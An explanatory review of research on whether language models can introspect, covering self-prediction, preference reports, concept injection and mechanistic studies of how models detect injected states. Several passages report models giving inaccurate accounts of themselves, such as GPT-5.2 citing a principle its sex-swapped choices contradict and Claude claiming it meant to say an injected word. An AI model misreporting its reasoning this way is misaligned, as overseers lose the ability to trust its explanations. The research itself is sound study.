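Sometimes the outsider can be simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues used simple classifiers to match models' reports about their hidden states. In one of the experiments they re-examined, by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". Ji-An's team sorted the sentences into two groups by a measurement of Llama's hidden state, showed Llama some labeled examples, and asked it to label others. Llama did much better than chance, but it may not have been reporting on its hidden state. The team had built the measurement to separate moral violations from acceptable acts, so Llama could have succeeded by judging whether the acts were wrong.

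Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before building the measurement. The measurement still tracked a definite property of the hidden state, but that property no longer matched what the sentences meant. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. Another version of the experiment used no moral labels and defined the groups by the main way the hidden states varied. In that version, the classifiers matched or beat Llama using only the initial codes for the words.

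They found the same thing when a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. Other researchers had asked models to predict how strongly their hidden states favoured the learned answer. Google's Gemma 3-27B was right 48% of the time, and a classifier that saw only the codes for "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had 30, but it does show how much can be predicted from the input alone.

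Like the success of Nisbett and Bellows's observers, the classifiers' success doesn't show that the reporter has no introspective access. The shuffled-label test is also very demanding. Someone who reliably reports her headaches would fail if we asked her to report the activity of an arbitrary group of neurons.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Another way to rule out guessing is to give a model arbitrary preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, always chose between condos, and another, Thor, between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew the weight each agent gave to each attribute at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50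 choices by each agent but not the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models before fine-tuning correlated with the estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos explains very little of the accuracy.

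Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on the correct weights for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reports explained about 55% of the variation in the weights, compared with 25–29% before. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled.

These reports clearly contain information about how the models choose. But an untrained model that has never seen Macbeth's choices is a weak observer to compare them with, because anyone who had read the 50 training choices could have estimated his weights with ordinary statistics. Someone who worked out the original random weights exactly would have matched the models' actual weights at 0.84 and 0.87, better than the models' reports did even after the extra training.

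The models may also have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings the same way they learn other facts about a character, then used that fact both to choose and to report. Singh and colleagues note that accurate reports could come from such stored knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know whether the models introspect.

### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

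If a model predicts its own behaviour from stored facts, its predictions should go out of date when that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On texts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

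Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar effect with explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B to generate explanations of whether and how its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint, from the prompt. The explanations in the training data described the model's behaviour before training. The researchers penalised changes in this behaviour during training, but the behaviour still changed somewhat.

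When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model usually described the new behaviour, even though no training example had described it. It did so in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% of cases about whether it would judge a user more kindly if the user's story was in the first person, and 63% of cases about whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal.

The effect depended on the penalty. Without it, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. So developers can't assume a model's explanations will keep matching its behaviour while they train it on something else.

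Guo and colleagues copied parts of the hidden state from one prompt to another, a technique called activation patching. When a copy changed the model's answer, it also tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty used much of the same computation to answer and to explain.

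### Reading its own hidden state

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis that a model can learn to explain its own internal computations better than other models can explain them. They call this the *privileged access hypothesis*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the core hypotheses of research into models' internal mechanisms.

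Their main experiment used features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in the model's hidden state that becomes active for a certain kind of text. For example, a good description of a feature that became active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names". The researchers fine-tuned several models to describe features, feeding each feature's numbers directly into the models. Another model then scored the descriptions of new features against reference descriptions. A harder test used whole hidden states and scored how well each description predicted when those states would be active.

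| Explainer | Features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen and much better than a larger model in its family, but no better than a close relative. The larger model improved greatly after the researchers trained a translation from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to its own. On whole hidden states, Qwen and the larger model did worse than reusing the description of the most similar training feature, so they were poor observers.

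All the explainers received the same numbers, so Llama-3.1-8B had no private cue. It was better at reading them, as a person is better than a stranger at reading her own shorthand. The close relative may have learned to encode information in a similar way, which would explain its score. Li and colleagues also report a self-advantage when models predict the effects of altering the hidden state or removing part of the input.

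### Explanations that help others predict

We can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed how each would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two details. They guessed first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

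gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign of self-knowledge. But a model that believes age matters in heart disease will both use age in its diagnosis and mention it in its explanation, while a model with different medical beliefs might reach the same diagnosis for other reasons. The advantage could therefore come from each model's beliefs about heart disease, without any knowledge of itself.

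Roughly 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Newer models still make simple mistakes about themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem, but nearly always answered 622 once the researchers added a short misleading statement. When asked, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

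Zeng and colleagues compare each model's score with that of a simple rule that always gives the model's typical answer. Otherwise, a model whose answers change only 5% of the time could score 95% by always predicting that its answer won't change. Training raised the average scores of three model families and helped somewhat on kinds of questions they hadn't trained on. But after running tests across different models, the researchers concluded that the gains may not come from privileged access.

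*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studied mistakes and oddities in models' responses to ordinary prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They also asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Claude read the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools that describe that model's hidden state.

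None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers had edited and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Even a model that learned to describe its own features as accurately as Li and colleagues' Llama might therefore be unable to explain why it did something.

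Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The researchers don't call this introspection. Doing better than the untrained model couldn't show introspection, because another model might learn to make the same predictions just as well from the same examples.

### Does a model know when it is right?

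Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private cues about whether a model would answer a question correctly. They trained simple classifiers to predict this from the model's own hidden state as it read the question, and others to predict it from a different model's hidden state. Across full sets of questions, the classifiers trained on the other model's hidden state usually predicted just as well.

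One reason is that models tend to find the same questions hard. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A model that could predict only its own success on factual questions could therefore use that to predict another model's success about 80% of the time. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden state had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on maths questions. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which might happen if a model were retrieving facts it happened to have learned.

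This second test handicaps the outsider, because any sign of its own success points to the wrong prediction on every question. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret. But the handicap exists only if a hidden state contains information specific to one model, so the result still suggests that models have private cues about what they know. A classifier read these cues, and the models themselves might not be able to report them.

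### Access, simulation, memory or fit?

The studies asked different questions and gave their observers very different evidence.

| Study | Question about the model | Observer's evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | What would it answer? | The same training examples | Self-prediction 13 to 17 points better on short answers, but no better on "Are you sure?" |
| Song and colleagues | Which sentence or word is better? | Probabilities from similar models | No self-advantage |
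| Singh and colleagues | Which group is its hidden state in? | Initial codes for the input | Observer did as well or better |
| Plunkett and colleagues | How much does each attribute count? | General knowledge, without the choices | 0.54 and 0.50 for the model, 0.10 and −0.01 for the observer |
| Guo and colleagues | Would it answer differently without a cue? | The model's old behaviour | Explanations followed the new behaviour in 63 to 82% of conflicts |
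| Li and colleagues | What does this feature respond to? | The same numbers and training | Better than unrelated models, level with close relatives |
| Mayne and colleagues | Why did it give this answer? | The same question and answer | The model's own explanations helped more |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nine kinds of question about its behaviour | The model's typical answers | Some skill, with no clear sign of privileged access |
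| Karvonen and colleagues | Would an edit change its behaviour? | The conversation, with or without hidden-state tools | The tools didn't help |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Will it answer correctly? | Another model's hidden state | Small advantage on disputed factual questions, none in maths |

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeed by self-simulation, for example by first working out internally that they would say "Fuji" and then picking out the "u". This explains why the models fail on film reviews, since they can't compose a whole review internally before they start to reply. It also explains why a model's predictions change when its behaviour does, and why Guo and colleagues found that answers and explanations share so much computation. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would be a kind of privileged access, but it doesn't meet their stricter standard for introspection.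 Simulation also shows what a model would do but not why. For example, simulating one choice between two condos wouldn't reveal how much Macbeth cares about each of five attributes.

Stored facts are a better explanation for Macbeth's weights than for Binder and colleagues' results, because a model is unlikely to have stored the second letter of answers it hasn't yet given. Stored facts also don't easily explain why GPT-4o and Qwen described their new behaviour when their training had covered only their old behaviour.

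A model's natural fit to its own representations accounts for most of what Li and colleagues found, since closely related models did equally well and a translation helped the larger model so much. This fit may also explain part of GPT-4o's difficulty in predicting Llama.

None of these results requires a model to have a separate ability to monitor its own processing, though they don't rule one out. The most informative test of behaviour predictions would be to fine-tune a near-twin on the same examples and score both models only where their behaviour differs. To test reports of reasons, researchers need to change a cause inside the model that leaves no trace in the text, as concept injection does, and see whether the report changes too.

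## Can a report be checked by altering the state it describes?

Suppose the anxious man drinks coffee every morning and usually reports anxiety soon afterwards. He may be noticing how he feels, or he may just believe that coffee makes him anxious. His wife could find out by tossing a coin each morning and secretly making decaf when it lands heads. If he goes only by his belief, he will report anxiety equally often on both kinds of morning. If he reports it more often on the mornings with regular coffee, his reports must depend on something the caffeine changed.

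On ordinary mornings, a deadline may make him anxious and also lead him to expect anxiety, so his reports could match his state for a year without depending on it. Using a coin flip to decide whether he gets caffeine breaks that link, because it changes his state without his knowing the result. If caffeine reliably makes him anxious, his wife also knows roughly when he should report anxiety.

But caffeine also speeds up his heart, and he may be going by his pulse. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this kind of problem *causal bypassing* in 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intervention can produce an accurate report through a causal path that doesn't include the state being reported. Ideally, an experimenter would change one known state and nothing else that the reporter could use.

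### Intentions produced by an electrode

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations and stimulate the cortex with a weak current to find the areas they must not damage. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported doing this with seven patients. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel that they wanted to move a limb, or to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved or spoken, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they denied having moved.

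These reports clearly depended on what the current did to the brain. But nobody could check whether "I wanted to move my hand" was true, because the patient's report was the only evidence that the current had produced this intention. The researchers could check the claims about movement, and they found that patients reported movements they hadn't made and denied movements they had. Patients seem to have reported the movements their brains had prepared or predicted, whether or not their muscles had carried them out.

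### Planting a concept in a model

With a language model, researchers can choose the content of the state they plant. Lindsey did this with concept injection, which starts by making a vector, a list of numbers that he can add to the hidden state. To make one for "bread", he asked Claude to "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average hidden state for the same request about other words:

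bread vector = hidden state for "bread" − average hidden state for other words

The subtraction removes whatever the requests have in common, so what remains should represent bread in particular. He made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words.

Next, he gave the model a prompt explaining that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials. It ended by asking, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" From just before this question until the end of the reply, he added the vector at one layer:

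new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × bread vector

On control trials he asked the same question and added nothing. The prompt was identical in both kinds of trial, so a classifier that saw only the input could not tell them apart.

### What counts as noticing

The first two of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness are *accuracy* and *grounding*. A model's description of its state is accurate if it is true, and grounded if it would have been different had the state been different. Researchers can test both by injecting a state into the model, because they know what they injected and can inject something else to see whether the description changes.

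The third is *internality*, meaning that the state must not influence the description through text the model has already written. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed something odd. Anyone reading the reply could have noticed it too. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept.

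The fourth criterion, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to register something about its own state before describing it. Suppose we push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the push made it the most likely next word. The answer is true, but the model didn't need to recognize anything about itself to give it. A push towards "bread", by contrast, gives a model no obvious reason to answer yes when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey treats such an answer as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and says he has not demonstrated it directly.

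### How often models notice

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, did best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds results for the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

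| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms on control trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The Qwen and Llama figures are for the best layer and leave out incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures. Gemma's rate of reporting an injection rose to about 39% when the researchers doubled its strength. Even where no false alarms were observed, the true rate may be above zero, since a model with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce none in 30 trials about a fifth of the time.

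A correct report is strong evidence of an injection, but silence is only weak evidence against one. If an injection is 50% likely beforehand and Claude fails to report and name one, the probability falls only to about 44%. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model said it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections don't solve the problem, because the concept then dominates what the model writes. After a strong injection of "vegetables", a model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

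### Is the model just readier to say yes?

Injecting a vector might simply make a model more inclined to answer yes, or less confident in answering no. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also considered whether Claude claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he told Claude it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

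Lederman and Mahowald asked questions much closer to the original. At one layer and strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in another model. At those layers, it accepted the false claims less often than it reported an injected thought, so the effect is real but smaller than it appears in the table. Some of Qwen's yes answers apparently came from a general tendency to accept strange claims while its hidden state was disturbed, which control trials without an injection can't detect.

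*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a more specific version of the objection, that some vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". If so, the opposite vector should favour "no". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions led Gemma to report an injection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

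### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald's main claim is that models can detect that something has happened without identifying what. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Wrong guesses were generally more common, more concrete and more pleasant words than the injected ones. If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

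They propose that models name the right concept only because the injection continues while they write and eventually makes them say it. In support, they found that Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while correct answers took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may know that something influenced them but have to guess what it was.

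The wrong guesses don't show what happens on the other trials. Qwen might sometimes recognize the concept and say "apple" whenever it doesn't. A better test is to stop the injection before the model replies. When this was done, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, and for injections in the later half of the network it mentioned the concept much less, as Lederman and Mahowald predicted. But for injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. These include the layers where its reports were most specific to itself, which provide the most convincing evidence of detection, so the explanation is least secure there.

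*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that some of an injected concept's content reaches the model's report. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then removed it and asked the model to choose among nine concepts. Its choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options down to six in the worst condition and three in the best.

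Since the injection had already stopped, it can't have been pushing the model towards the word as the model answered. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection may persist in the stored hidden state and affect the answer without the model recognizing them. *Latent Introspection* accepts that general anomaly detection combined with such traces could explain the results. For now, a model's claim that something happened deserves more trust than its description of what happened.

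### A prompt mistaken for an injection

Singh and colleagues ask whether models detect injections or only notice that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, a trial is unusual exactly when it contains an injection. So Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

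Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But when the only choices were an injection or nothing, they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

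The low false-alarm rates in the table therefore apply only to a choice between an injection and an ordinary prompt. An observer who also has to allow for strange prompts should expect many more false alarms. The models may still have been right about their own states. A prompt about an obsession probably changes the hidden state, and someone with a tune in her head may be right about the tune but wrong about whether she heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But they add that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, so correct answers alone can't prove self-monitoring.

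In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that such an alarm would fail. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which. They scored only the first thing the model would write, so it couldn't use its own reply as evidence. Three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were right 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

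The size of the disturbance doesn't explain this, because random vectors of the same size left the models below chance. An odd word in the text doesn't explain it either, because putting the concept word into the list without an injection rarely led the models to choose its position. But a single odd word is a much milder manipulation than Singh and colleagues' prompt. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that each model located best. False alarms were sometimes very common. When Llama had to answer with digits in a shuffled order, it named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection.

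### Which parts of the model carry the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, traces how an injection leads Gemma to answer yes. Gemma has *gate features* that promote "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called *evidence carriers*, each respond to particular kinds of disturbance. One responds to geological terms, so it becomes active when the injected concept is granite. Together, the evidence carriers reduce the activity of the gate features, which allows Gemma to answer yes.

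The researchers tested this by returning the top 200 gate features to their normal activity during an injection. Detection fell from about 40% to 10%. But when they made Gemma begin its answer as if it had detected something, it still named the concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before the change. So Gemma seems to use largely separate mechanisms for reporting an injection and for naming the concept. This helps explain the apples, since many different disturbances lead to the same "yes".

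Zou and colleagues found a similar division in attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. A set of 32 "gate heads" affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. In one test, they copied the gate heads' activity from an injection at one position and the router heads' activity from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%.

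Training seems to create the default "no". Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one, before it was trained as an assistant. Another model, OLMo, gave nearly no false alarms after it had learned to prefer the better of two answers.

The same kind of training may also make models deny too much. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's hidden state that makes it refuse requests, detection of injections rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. If the probability of an injection is 50% beforehand, a "no" from the original model lowers it only to 47%, while a "no" from the altered model lowers it to 28%. The original model evidently had information about its state that it didn't report. So a chatbot that denies having any access to its own states may be repeating a trained habit.

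### Taking credit for someone else's word

Lindsey also used injection to change what Claude said about its own intentions. He asked it to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while Claude read the sentence, it more often claimed it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have the same effect.

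Claude's answer therefore depended on its hidden state before the reply, but the answer was false because Lindsey had chosen the word. The case is much like choice blindness, in which people explain why they preferred a photograph they had rejected. It also resembles that of the patients who believed they had moved. In each case, an experimenter can show that a report depends on an internal state even though the report is false.

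### Changing a state on request

In a related experiment, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' hidden states moved towards the vector for that word. They moved less when he told the models not to think about it, but usually still more than for words he hadn't mentioned. Anyone who read the prompt would know which word to look for, so the models didn't need private knowledge of their states to do this.

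Aoki and colleagues removed that clue in their neurofeedback task, in which a model repeats a fixed sentence and tries to raise a score without knowing what the score measures. They rewarded positive sentiment in some sessions and negative sentiment in others, and gave random scores in the rest. If a model could control its sentiment, the measured sentiment should have risen in the positive sessions and fallen in the negative ones. On sentences from film reviews, sentiment measured in the middle layer rose in all three kinds of session, and the model also rated the sentence as positive more often. Most of the change therefore did not depend on the score.

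Aoki and colleagues found only modest effects, concentrated in the film-review sentences and in one small model, Qwen3-8B, where 19 of 30 comparisons were significant. In the larger Qwen3-32B, only 6 of 30 were. They point out that success would be evidence of control through privileged access, but failure doesn't show that a model lacks it.

### From planted states to ordinary ones

If a model passes an injection test, its report depended on the state the researchers planted, but we still don't know whether to believe its account of how it added two numbers or why it recommended a flat. An injected vector is large and out of place, while an ordinary decision involves many small influences that belong there. A model could notice the vector without being able to tell which of those influences mattered.

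In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a sign that a report about an ordinary preference depends on that preference. They trained a Qwen model to choose for 100 imaginary characters with random tastes, as in the earlier Macbeth experiment. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated with the intended tastes at 0.82, but its descriptions of its preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to describe its preferences.

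They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, with one model in each pair starting from the earlier version and the other from the later one. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both tasks, while inaccurate ones relied most on layer 49 to choose and layer 38 to report.

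This suggests that a report is more trustworthy when it uses the same parts of the model as the decision. If the method works elsewhere, an observer could apply it without knowing whether the report is true. But every accurate reporter started from the later version and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so the measure may reflect some other difference between the versions.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to report internal states that an observer can check exactly. Proprioception is the sense of where your limbs are without looking. Many current models process each word with a few of their many small networks, called experts, and Geiping asks the model which expert scored highest at a given layer for a word such as "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess would almost always be wrong, but anyone running the model can look up the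 answer.

The answers used in training have to come from the current version of the model, because its internal states change as it learns and out-of-date answers would teach it to guess from the text. Geiping reports that models learned several such tasks without losing other abilities. A model with this skill could report which expert handled "cat", but a user would still need other evidence to find out why the model chose the word.
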